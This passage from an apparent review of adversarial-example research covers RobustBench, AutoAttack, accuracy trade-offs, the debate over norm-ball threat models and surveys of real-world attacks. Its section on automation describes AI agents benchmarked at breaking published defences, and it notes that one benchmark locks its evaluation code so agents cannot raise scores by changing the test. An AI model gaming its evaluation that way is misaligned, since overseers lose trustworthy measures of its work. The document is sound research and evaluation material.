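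One of the thirteen, called k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. By design, a small change to the image alters which outputs survive, so the network's predictions change abruptly and the gradient gives an attacker very little information.

Tramèr and colleagues said that nobody had yet tested the thirteen defences well enough to know whether the ideas behind them had merit. The researchers behind twelve of the defences accepted that the new attacks worked, and those behind the thirteenth did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that no single attack would have been enough for all thirteen, and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need careful tuning to each defence.

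### AutoAttack and RobustBench

That made it hard to rank defences, because a ranking needs one test that works on every entry. Earlier competitions at the NeurIPS conference, in 2017 and 2018, had closing dates, so they recorded only the best defences at the time. The website RobustML listed researchers' claims and relied on outsiders to test them, but they did not do so often enough. For RobustBench, Croce and colleagues instead chose a strong automatic attack and limited the ranking to models on which such an attack is reliable.

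Two of the group, Croce and Hein, had published the attack, AutoAttack, in 2020. It runs four attacks in a row:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use in training.
2. The same search with a different loss, based on the gap between the score of the correct label and the highest score of any other label.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label.
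4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that searches at random and uses no gradients.

Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant doesn't change its answers, but it can flatten the first loss, cross-entropy, until a gradient search stalls. The second loss avoids this by dividing one difference between scores by another, so the constant cancels out.

Each attack in AutoAttack tries only the images on which the earlier attacks failed. Users don't have to choose a step size, which removes one common way for researchers to run too weak a test of their own defence. Croce and colleagues also evaluate models independently of the people who built them. For almost all the models they tested, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported.

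RobustBench fixes the budgets too. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the l-infinity budget is 8/255 and the l2 budget is 0.5. On ImageNet, the l-infinity budget is 4/255. Scores from different tracks are therefore not comparable. A change of 8/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 picture has an l2 length of 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget, so it is easier to score well on the l2 track.

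The rules also restrict which models can enter. A model must have gradients that are generally non-zero, give its answer without randomness, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These restrictions match the three sources of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues found two years earlier. Croce and colleagues argue that most uncertified defences that break these restrictions only make gradient attacks harder, and that each one needs a hand-designed attack to test it properly.

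A defence therefore had to be easy to attack automatically to be ranked. Randomized smoothing provides robustness certificates, but its usual form is ineligible because it uses random noise. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard. They preferred reliable scores for some defences to inflated scores for all of them, and said they would relax the rules if better standard tests appeared.

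After so many defences had failed, it was reasonable to limit the leaderboard to those that AutoAttack can test. Croce and colleagues observe that the best entries are all variants of adversarial training with PGD, improved by extra data and other refinements. Because of this restriction, the ranking can't show whether adversarial training is the best defence available or only the best of those eligible.

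Even eligible models sometimes need further testing. The k-Winners-Take-All defense had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4 percent, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5 percent. The main warning sign came from AutoAttack's last step, where the black-box attack beat the white-box ones by more than ten points, one of the five symptoms. Croce and colleagues reran the black-box attack from 30 random starts and got 7.4 percent. They then added an automatic warning, which appears whenever the black-box attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points, and a separate column for the lowest accuracy from any attack.

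Before RobustBench, a reader comparing two defences often had to compare two home-made attacks as well, and the defence tested with the weaker attack looked better. Schwinn and colleagues blame the field's slow progress on a race for better benchmark numbers without rigorous evaluation, which encouraged defences that failed when tested properly. RobustBench's common attack removes much of the temptation to skip rigorous evaluation, but it does not address the separate complaint that the norm ball may be the wrong thing to measure.

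Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small lp changes as "necessary but not sufficient". They also warn that a good score on the benchmark does not guarantee that a model is safe in use, because the tests may not represent all realistic threats.

### Rising scores and the cost in clean accuracy

Scores have risen substantially on the main track, CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. In 2017, the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8 percent accuracy under a 20-step attack. The leading RobustBench entry scored 65.87 percent in October 2020 and 66.56 percent in March 2021. Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 percent in 2024 and estimated that people would score only about 90 percent on the same test. Later that year, MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training, raised the record to 75.28 percent.

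That record still stood in July 2026, when Bunzel noted in *VanillaBench* (2026) that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. This gap could mean that further gains now take too many resources or that researchers have moved on to other problems, but the leaderboard alone doesn't show which.

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy, but they rarely say what an ordinary classifier achieves on the same pictures. A reader who sees 84 percent can't tell whether the defence lowered accuracy by two points or ten. To find out, Bunzel collected the missing figures for all 186 models on four RobustBench tracks.

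The main track has 98 models, published between 2018 and 2024. On average they classify 87.5 percent of clean pictures correctly and 53.4 percent under AutoAttack. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5 percent of the clean pictures right, 12 points more. Part of that gap comes from network design, since many robust models use older designs. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design, the average gap fell to 7.6 points. For the 41 models with an exact match, it was 7.9 points, so most of the remaining gap seems to come from the robust training.

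The most robust models do better than average but still give something up. The table shows the top model on each of the four tracks, all of them versions of MeanSparse.

| Track and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
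| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Robust models lose much more accuracy on the harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, the best robust model misclassifies about a quarter of unaltered pictures, compared with 4 percent for the best ordinary model.

On CIFAR-10, the loss of clean accuracy in robust models has shrunk over time, though not steadily. Robust models published in 2020 averaged 84.6 percent clean accuracy, compared with 93.2 percent in 2023 and 91.4 percent in 2024. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the smallest loss on the main track, at 4.3 points.

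Whether a robust model is worth its lower accuracy on normal pictures depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that an ordinary classifier gets 99.5 percent of normal pictures right and none of the attacked ones, while the record-holding robust model gets 93.6 and 75.3 percent. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust model is better only when attackers have altered more than about 7 percent of the incoming pictures. In a system where one successful attack does serious harm, a much smaller share would justify using it. But this calculation applies only if attackers keep to small changes within an l-infinity ball of 8/255. If they do something else, the 75.3 percent no longer applies, and the system is still less accurate on normal pictures.

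### Automating the attacks

AutoAttack covers the models that RobustBench admits. For other models, someone still has to read the code, find out why the usual attack fails and write a better one. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether AI agents can do this work.

AutoAdvExBench is the most direct test. It started with 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 1,652 that seemed to be about defences against adversarial examples. It then sought a varied set with public code, but most of the code could not be made to run within a few hours, often because it depended on outdated software. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers, and the benchmark added 24 tidier versions written for a self-study course. The agent receives the code, 1,000 images and the familiar perturbation budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It succeeds if it cuts a model's accuracy to less than half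 of its clean accuracy.

The best agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 real defences, or 21 percent. An agent built on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but a much smaller share of the real defences, so performance on clean teaching examples was a poor predictor of performance on ordinary research code.

Carlini and colleagues divided the job into four steps, which shows where the agents got stuck. The Claude 3.7 agent got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form, obtained gradients from 22, mounted a working one-step attack on 13 and mounted a full PGD attack on 11. Old code caused much of the trouble, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The agents also failed on obfuscated gradients, which exist but don't give an attack a useful direction. The agent never worked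 out how to repair them, a step that Tramèr and colleagues thought would always need a person.

These results are too old to support that view, because the models date from early 2025 and AI agents have become far better at long programming tasks since then. The attempts also cost only 51 cents to $3.74 per defence, so even a modest success rate would be useful to somebody checking hundreds of papers.

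The AutoAdvExBench paper calls its benchmark "proxy-free" because breaking published defences is exactly what researchers in this field do, and a program can check the result. The benchmark does match the researchers' job, but its 51 defences are designed to stop an attacker confined to a norm ball. An agent that broke all of them would show great skill at evaluating defences but reveal little about the attacks that deployed systems face.

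*Auto-ART* (2026) automates the checks that come before and around an attack. Its test for hidden gradients caught 11 of 12 set-ups known to have them, though with so few cases the true rate could be as low as 64 percent. Its quick score ranked ten models similarly to AutoAttack, with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order. All ten came from the RobustBench leaderboard, so this doesn't show how the score behaves on unusual defences that need a hand-made attack.

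Researchers now also use the norm ball to test whether AI systems can do research. In *MLS-Bench*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to invent a better method for each of 140 problems from across machine learning. Eight of the problems concern trustworthy learning, and four of those are norm-ball tasks: designing a white-box l-infinity attack, a black-box l-infinity attack, an attack that changes only a few pixels, and an improved form of adversarial training. The methods the agents have to beat include PGD and AutoAttack.

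The scale runs from 0 for the weakest human method on a measure to 50 for the strongest, and averages can fall below 50 when different methods win on different measures. Across the eight trustworthy-learning tasks, the best human methods averaged 45.6. GPT-5.4, the highest-scoring of the five agents, averaged 31.8 on its first attempt and 39.4 after revising its work. These averages also cover privacy, poisoned training data and the removal of learned information, so they only loosely measure how well the agents handle norm-ball problems.

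The norm ball suits the testing of AI research agents for the same reasons it suited human researchers. Lyu and colleagues lock the evaluation code and let agents edit only the method under study, so that agents can't raise their scores by changing the test. An agent can therefore propose a new attack or training method, but not a different threat model.

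## The 2018 argument that real attackers are not so constrained

In July 2018, while researchers were still publishing and breaking defences against small changes, Gilmer and colleagues asked who would attack a real system in this way. They found much the same rules in well over fifty recent papers and looked for a product or service whose attackers would have to follow them. They could not find one. Their argument has four steps:

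1. Researchers who say that a defence improves security should name at least one real system whose attackers fit the threat model.
2. Under the usual rules, the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly, supposedly so slightly that nobody would notice.
3. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case of an attacker who has to work that way.
4. A better score under these rules therefore has no clear relationship to security.

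The argument applies only to work motivated by security. Gilmer and colleagues did not object to studying small changes to learn how networks generalise, and they exempted an older spam study that gave a realistic reason for its l0 budget. They also accepted that a realistic example might be found later.

They ask only for a rough sketch of an example, which may concern a future threat, though they prefer threats that already exist. They also ask whether an attacker with the stated goal would choose this method, which is harder to answer. If the attacker could reach that goal more easily without causing a misclassification at all, the threat model has probably missed something important about the system.

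Gilmer and colleagues qualify their own description of the usual rules. Many papers use budgets large enough for people to see the change, so the norm ball doesn't quite match any realistic attacker. The closest match is an attacker whose changes must be undetectable, but that attacker could also shift the whole picture by one pixel, which few people would notice even though it is a large change in any lp norm.

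### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by whether they must start from an image they did not choose, and by what the image they submit must look like or do.

| Action space | Starting picture | Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Assigned | Nobody can tell the result from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving change | Assigned | The result still shows the same thing | Pirated stream of a boxing match |
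| Non-suspicious input | Free choice | A person would take it for a genuine input | Banned person passing face recognition and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Free choice | It carries a certain content or a working program | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Free choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone |

A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a program that compares the stream with the original broadcast. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they accept cropping, a wide border or a recording of a television screen. Some pirates have hidden whole films inside 360-degree videos. The stream must still show the fight, but it doesn't have to look like the original. Someone who posts intimate pictures to harass a person has similar freedom, as long as the victim remains recognisable.

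In the face-recognition example, a site has banned a group of people who want to get any one member inside. Cameras search for the banned faces. The guards don't know those faces, but they check that everyone's face is visible and watch for odd behaviour. A member of the group can therefore wear any disguise that passes for a real, mostly uncovered face. The disguise can look completely different from the wearer's own face, because the guards have never seen that face.

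A spammer's message must carry its advertisement, and a malware author's program must do its damage, but both attackers can build what they send from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition has even more freedom, because nobody is watching and the thief can hold anything up to the camera.

Gilmer and colleagues had no example of an attacker who needed changes to be undetectable. Many attackers would prefer to be subtle, since a subtle attack is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from a different picture. A defence that stops only invisible changes makes an attack less convenient but may not prevent it.

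### Testing the usual stories

Researchers who did name a threat tended to describe the same few scenarios. Gilmer and colleagues examined whether the attacker in each scenario would bother to make a small, calculated change.

The most common example is a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car fails to recognise it. An attacker who wants a crash can put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle, which is hard to achieve with a subtle alteration. Researchers who had fooled a classifier with a physical stop sign used conspicuous markings. Cars also have to cope with signs blown down by the wind and pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs on them, so their designers can't rely on perfect sign recognition anyway. Carlini and colleagues list road signs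 among possible targets but concede in a footnote that attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

Malware authors choose their own files, but some defences for malware detectors assume that the attacker changes a few features of a randomly chosen malicious file. The more sophisticated authors already encrypt the damaging part and randomise the code that decrypts it, and they consider the detector's features only when doing so helps them.

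Another story is about a cheque altered so that a cash machine reads a larger amount. A bank employee who compares the image with the transaction will see the true amount and reverse the payment, so an ordinary forgery may work better. A licence plate can be altered so that a traffic camera misreads it, but people may review the photographs. A clear spray that overexposes the picture, a retractable cover or fake mud would defeat human reviewers too. Patterned glasses can make a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone with access to a building, but a guard may compare the wearer with the matching photograph. A good prosthetic disguise would fool both the system and the guard.

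The cheque, the licence plate and the guarded entrance are all weak examples because a near-invisible change leaves the true content visible, so it misleads the machine but not a person who checks the machine's work. Invisibility helps an attacker only when someone looks at the picture and would stop the attack if it seemed altered, but cannot correct the classifier's mistake, and few systems meet both conditions.

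### Two cases that fit better

Medical fraud comes closer to a case where an attacker would need to keep changes small. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, imagined insurers that pay for a treatment only if an algorithm confirms the diagnosis from a scan. A dishonest clinic could submit a sick patient's scan in place of a healthy patient's. But X-rays, retinal images and photographs of skin are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so the insurer could catch the swap by comparing each scan with the patient's earlier ones. A small change to the healthy patient's own scan would pass that check. Human reviewers might not catch it either, because specialists often disagree about borderline scans. Finlayson and colleagues built classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma, and PGD attacks succeeded against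 all three, with and without access to the model.

This case justifies studying small changes to a particular picture, but not assuming that the picture is chosen at random. The clinic would pick borderline patients, so an average over all patients could understate the risk. The scenario also depended on a practice that Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to adopt. Choosing the billing codes that pay the most is easier and needs no image, and some clinics already do it.

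Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, answered Gilmer and colleagues directly. They studied ad blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance, and called them "a perfect example" of a system for which the usual threat model is appropriate. The blocker runs in the user's browser, so publishers and ad networks can download and study it. An ad network has to get particular ads through and can't keep drawing new ones until one evades the blocker. The user also shouldn't notice the tampering. Tramèr and colleagues' altered images misled all seven visual ad detectors they attacked. In one demonstration, a Facebook user uploaded an altered picture that made the blocker hide another user's innocent post.

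The ad blocker fits the assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and starting picture well, but it fits the requirement of invisibility less well. Publishers want ads that look normal, but a faint, visible pattern would probably not spoil one. Tramèr and colleagues carried out the attacks themselves, so they showed that publishers could attack this way and had a motive, not that any publisher had done it. Their example is still the kind that Gilmer and colleagues had asked for. It supports research on ad blockers much more than it supports a general benchmark, and Gilmer and colleagues had said that if such a case emerged, researchers should study it rather than a broad range of hypothetical ones.

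### Submitting unaltered pictures

The norm-ball rules limit the size of the change and also forbid the attacker to choose the picture. Gilmer and colleagues give the test set attack as an example of what this excludes. In that attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong.

If a classifier errs on a share $r$ of ordinary pictures, an attacker needs $1/r$ tries on average to find a mistake. MeanSparse, the record holder under AutoAttack on RobustBench, classifies 93.6 percent of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Its error rate is therefore 0.064, and the attacker needs about 16 tries on average. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) reported 99.5 percent in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* for a large network without any training for robustness. Its error rate is 0.005, so the attacker needs about 200 tries on average. The attacker has a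 50 percent chance of success within 11 tries against the robust model and within 139 against the ordinary one.

On this measure, the robust model is about thirteen times easier to attack. Many of the defences Gilmer and colleagues reviewed had raised the error rate on clean pictures. The group concluded that researchers should assume such a defence makes a system less secure, unless they can justify the lost accuracy for a particular use.

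The comparison changes if the attacker can also alter the pictures. RobustBench lists an ordinary network whose accuracy falls from 94.8 percent to zero under AutoAttack, so an attacker can start from any picture it classifies correctly. MeanSparse does far better, although a tailored attack has lowered its robust accuracy from 75.3 to 73.1 percent. At 73.1 percent, an attacker who can choose the starting picture needs to try about four. The extra attempts matter if each one carries a risk, but hardly at all if the attacker can test pictures privately on a copy of the model.

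The attack does the most damage when the attacker can repeat it. A classifier with fixed weights and no randomness gives the same wrong answer to the same picture every time, so one mistake is enough. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, estimated the error rate over $m$ submissions, when the attacker repeats the first mistake until the end, as

$$\tilde r = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}.$$

Over 10,000 submissions, MeanSparse would be wrong 99.8 percent of the time and the ordinary network 98 percent. To keep this error rate down to 5 percent, a classifier could make no more than about one mistake in 9,500 ordinary pictures. Goodfellow suspects that even the best possible classifier makes more mistakes than that on many tasks, because some pictures are ambiguous.

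Attackers who need one particular wrong answer need more tries. Goodfellow roughly estimates their chance of success on each try by dividing the error rate by the number of classes. With ten classes, the attacker would need about 160 tries against MeanSparse and 2,000 against the ordinary network. In speech recognition, where every possible sentence is a separate answer, the attack is not very effective.

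Whether the test set attack is practical depends on the consequences of failed attempts. Someone who tries one pair of patterned glasses after another at a guarded entrance risks arrest. Goodfellow says that in this case it is useful to know the share of people who could get in with the right glasses, because a low share discourages attempts. This is close to what robust accuracy measures, since the attacker cannot change faces. A low share is less of a deterrent if the attacker can buy the same face-recognition system and practise at home. The organisers of an attack can then search for a person whom the system reliably mistakes for someone with access, although they still have to recruit that person.

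A detector of faked images is in a much weaker position. Someone who wants to damage a politician can upload many fakes from anonymous accounts and see which ones get past the detector. Almost any damaging picture will do. Even a detector that is right 99 percent of the time can fail, because the attacker needs only one fake to get through, and passing the detector would then make that fake more convincing.

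Gilmer and colleagues found a harmless version of the attack on Twitter. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, had posted pictures that fooled it, including one of a granola bar, one of a traffic cone and one of a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. Fooling the app did not appear to require knowledge of machine learning or of how the app worked.

### Goodfellow's dissent

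Most of the group concluded from the test set attack that the number of mistakes should be reduced. They reasoned that errors over a larger volume of possible inputs can only make a classifier easier to attack. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed in a separate passage of the same paper and argued that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant.

His counterexample is the fast gradient sign method, which produces one altered picture for each starting picture. Together, these altered pictures take up no volume in the space of possible inputs, yet most undefended networks misclassify them, and anyone with the gradient can compute them. A model could therefore have very few errors by volume and still be easy to fool. He thinks security depends on whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models.

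In a keynote lecture earlier in 2018, Goodfellow said that between two models with the same volume of errors, he would choose the one whose mistakes are harder to find, less valuable to an attacker, made with less confidence, or not repeated on the same input. Of these differences, robust accuracy measures only how hard the mistakes are to find, and only in part.

The formula above supports him. The ordinary network makes about a thirteenth as many mistakes on clean pictures as MeanSparse, but over 10,000 submissions its error rate under attack is less than two points lower. Adversarial training doesn't help either, because it usually leaves the clean error rate unchanged or raises it. Adding randomness to the answers has limited value, because if the attacker finds a picture for which the model's most likely answer is wrong, submitting it repeatedly will still produce errors at least half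 the time.

Goodfellow proposes a model that keeps changing after deployment. The simplest version stores every input and refuses to classify any it has seen before, which stops an attacker from submitting the same input repeatedly. He offers this version only as an illustration. An attacker could get around it by adding a little noise to each copy, or by using a private copy of the model to find many different mistakes in advance. The model could also refuse to classify a legitimate email because two users received it.

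This disagreement is about what should replace the norm ball as a security test. Goodfellow was at least as blunt as his co-authors about the norm ball itself. One heading in his lecture reads "Real Attacks Will not be in the Norm Ball". He described the norm-ball problem as useful for basic research because it is clear and difficult, and he thought such research might one day help with practical security too.

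### Assuming the worst attacker

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues gave three reasons for studying robustness: to stop real attackers, to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, and to measure progress towards human ability. Only the first is the kind of security claim that Gilmer and colleagues had criticised.

The worst-case argument starts with the limits of random testing. If a system fails in one situation out of a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the failure. An attacker who searches for it may find it quickly. If a powerful attacker searches hard and finds nothing, that is strong evidence that bad luck won't cause a failure either.

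This is a good argument for deliberate searches, but a search provides evidence only about the situations it covers. Searching among changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value reveals little about fog, an odd camera angle or a sign lying in the grass. The argument therefore supports using norm balls only when they contain the dangerous situations.

Security researchers also traditionally assume a strong opponent. Kerckhoffs's rule belongs to this tradition, but it concerns only what the attacker knows. A norm ball departs from the tradition by restricting what the attacker can do. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, quotes a textbook's "Principle of Easiest Penetration", under which defenders must expect an intruder to use any available means. The usual tests therefore assume an attacker with extensive knowledge but limited options.

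It can also be unrealistic to assume that attackers have full knowledge of a defence. A social media site might ban a user after the first forbidden upload, which leaves the user little chance to study its filter. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that defences should first withstand simple attackers who try random alterations, because a defence that fails against them will also fail against a sophisticated attacker who is allowed the same alterations.

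The 2018 argument doesn't apply to the use of robustness as a measure of scientific progress. Changes that people barely notice can make an accurate classifier perform no better than guessing, or even worse, which suggests that it recognises objects very differently from a person. Carlini and colleagues treat this gap between classifiers and people as a measure of progress separate from ordinary accuracy. But researchers can narrow the measured gap by optimising the score directly, which Goodfellow said in his lecture was how they had got their best results.

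Norm-ball robustness may also make models somewhat more reliable where no attacker is likely to use small changes. Gilmer et al. (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, present evidence that errors on small calculated changes and on randomly corrupted images have the same underlying cause. If so, improvements on one should accompany improvements on the other.

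### What "necessary but not sufficient" establishes

Croce and colleagues defend the norm ball more modestly. They accept that real attackers have other options, and they cite the 2018 critique when they call robustness to small lp changes necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues take a similar position.

The logic is simple. Let $S(x)$ be everything that a real attacker could submit in place of the picture $x$. If the norm ball is part of that set, the real attacker can do everything the norm-ball attacker can, and possibly more:

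$$B_p(x,\epsilon) \subseteq S(x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{accuracy under } S \;\le\; \text{accuracy under } B_p .$$

A classifier with a robust accuracy of 10 percent therefore can't do better than 10 percent against this attacker, which justifies rejecting it if the attacker really has these powers.

Not every attacker can use every small change to an input. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can alter every pixel slightly, because the fight stays watchable. Someone who alters a real stop sign controls only the sign, and the light, distance and camera also affect the pixels that reach the classifier. A malware author can't use a change that stops the program from working, however few features it alters. Even when a harmful change is available, an attacker may be unable to find it if the site allows only a few attempts.

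Even when the condition holds, the result concerns the classifier, and a system can be secure or useful without a classifier that is robust in a norm ball. A voice assistant can notify its owner whenever it receives a command. The iPhone's face recognition uses a depth map as well as a photograph, which makes some attacks harder. Companies already use malware detectors that a motivated attacker could fool, often against unsophisticated attackers who have little reason to try.

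Herley explains why experience rarely settles whether a security measure is necessary. Refuting the claim that it is would require finding a secure system without it, but nobody can observe that a system is secure, only that nothing has gone wrong yet. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and that doesn't show the password was safe. Similarly, a classifier without norm-ball robustness could run for years without trouble, and that wouldn't refute the claim that such robustness is necessary.

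Herley's larger complaint is that claims of this kind provide no way to rank precautions. The set $S(x)$ for the boxing match also contains cropped, bordered and refilmed versions of the broadcast. Robustness to each of these is necessary in the same sense as robustness in the norm ball, so calling them necessary doesn't help a defender with limited time decide which to work on first.

For that, the defender needs to know what each kind of attack costs. An attacker who can choose will take the cheapest, so the cost of defeating the system is

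$$C = \min(c_{\text{ball}}, \, c_1, \, c_2, \, \dots),$$

where $c_{\text{ball}}$ is the cost of an attack inside the norm ball and the other terms are the costs of everything else that works. Suppose that designing a subtle alteration to a stop sign takes forty hours and knocking the sign over takes five minutes. A defence that raises the forty hours to four hundred leaves $C$ at five minutes. If the defence also makes the car worse at reading ordinary signs, the car is less safe than before.

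Gilmer and colleagues tested a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small changes to images of handwritten digits. When they altered only the background, but by as much as they liked, the network classified none of the digits correctly. Its accuracy against an attacker who can make either kind of change is therefore zero, however accurate it is against small changes alone.

The formula also shows when the norm ball would matter. Goodfellow suspects that security works like a logical "and", with performance under attack staying near zero if any part of the defence is missing. Improving one part may then bring no measurable benefit until the others are in place. If so, research on norm balls could be worthwhile even though current gains do nothing to stop real attackers, as long as researchers also work on the easier attacks.

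Ad blockers show how this could happen. According to Tramèr and colleagues, Facebook routinely evaded one popular blocker by scrambling the page code, invisible to users, behind the word "Sponsored". As long as a blocker relies on that code, publishers have no reason to calculate pixel changes, and a more robust image classifier would make no difference. Once a blocker uses only the page as it appears on the screen, scrambling the code stops working. Publishers then have to change the image the classifier receives, and its robustness to small changes affects how many ads get through.

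## How deployed systems have been attacked

Gilmer and colleagues made their case in 2018 mainly by reasoning about what attackers would want. Since then, researchers have examined products in use, surveyed the people who run them and tried laboratory attacks on commercial cars.

In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe what a team at Microsoft learned from full access to machine-learning systems with millions of users. They agreed with Gilmer and colleagues that the small changes most papers study were not a significant concern for such systems. Most of the relevant attackers could not make small changes to a model's input, and no attacker would be limited to them. Cruder attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop.

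The weaknesses Evtimov and colleagues found often lay in the code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, later models had to process data outside their normal range. Making each model more accurate would not fix that. They also found that attacks seldom worked the first time, even when the attacker knew every detail of the system, so they suggested that a system should stop answering a user who submits several wrong inputs.

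### What practitioners report

In 2020 Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations about threats to their machine-learning systems. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisations worried most about poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. Most had heard of adversarial examples, but *Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) quotes the remark that the subject "looks futuristic". Only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

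*The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) contrasts more than 2,300 research papers in six years with a survey in which almost 90 percent of organisations said they were not equipped to protect their models. These figures show how little attention companies paid to the problem, but not how often attacks occurred.

In their 2022 survey of 139 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues found that some had experienced evasion, in which an attacker alters an input to mislead a model, or poisoning. Ordinary security problems such as botnets and stolen computing resources seemed to worry the practitioners more. The reported evasions did not necessarily involve small, calculated changes. Fewer than 30 percent of the practitioners said they knew anything about machine-learning security, so many might not have recognised an evasion attack.

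*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about what outsiders could access in one of their projects. Only 4.1 percent described a system in which outsiders had both the model and a way to submit inputs, which a white-box attack needs. 34.6 percent described a system in which outsiders had the access needed for a black-box attack.

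Black-box attackers also need enough queries. The table compares the number that practitioners said they allowed with the number that published attacks needed.

| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | about 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
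| Unlimited | about 16% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on a middle range of query limits that is rare in practice. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the owner allows more. The last three rows together show that about 24 percent of the practitioners ran systems open to such an attack.

Many of these systems did not use photographs. Just over half of the practitioners worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 values, fewer than the 3,072 in a small CIFAR-10 picture. The answers are self-reported, and Grosse and colleagues warn that attackers may find routes the practitioners don't know about. They suggest that the small share of exposed systems may help explain why researchers have found so few incidents.

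### Phishing pages and spam

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) is the best-known study of how attackers actually behave. It grew out of a research seminar in July 2022, where several people from industry said that "real attackers guess". To check this, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

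Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a cybersecurity company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing pages, fake websites that trick people into giving up passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing samples, which human experts had to sort. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They closely examined a small subset of the others and found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

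Phishing attackers should benefit from subtle changes to a page, because victims will leave if the page looks wrong but cannot correct the detector's mistake. Even so, the pages in the subset relied on old tricks.

The sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. Someone who had optimised a page against the detector could have made the detector confidently misclassify it, and experts would then never have reviewed that page. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks work against a modern detector, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses optimised attacks.

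Facebook's spam filter illustrates why calculated attacks may be unattractive. Its first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Every layer mixes machine learning with other methods, and deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The filter's response is delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer can't easily tell which part of a message caused it. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds that every evasion attack begins with reconnaissance and describes simple ways to detect existing attacks at that stage.

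Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 competition in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-place team's approach, even though it ranks lower by number of queries. Of the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

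An attacker can search for small changes without computing a gradient, as AutoAttack's random search does, so the study's title does not rule out such changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to that title by assuming an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one. Such an attacker might still produce the small changes that norm-ball research studies. The norm ball's realism depends on how the altered inputs differ from ordinary ones, and the phishing pages are better evidence of that than the absence of gradients.

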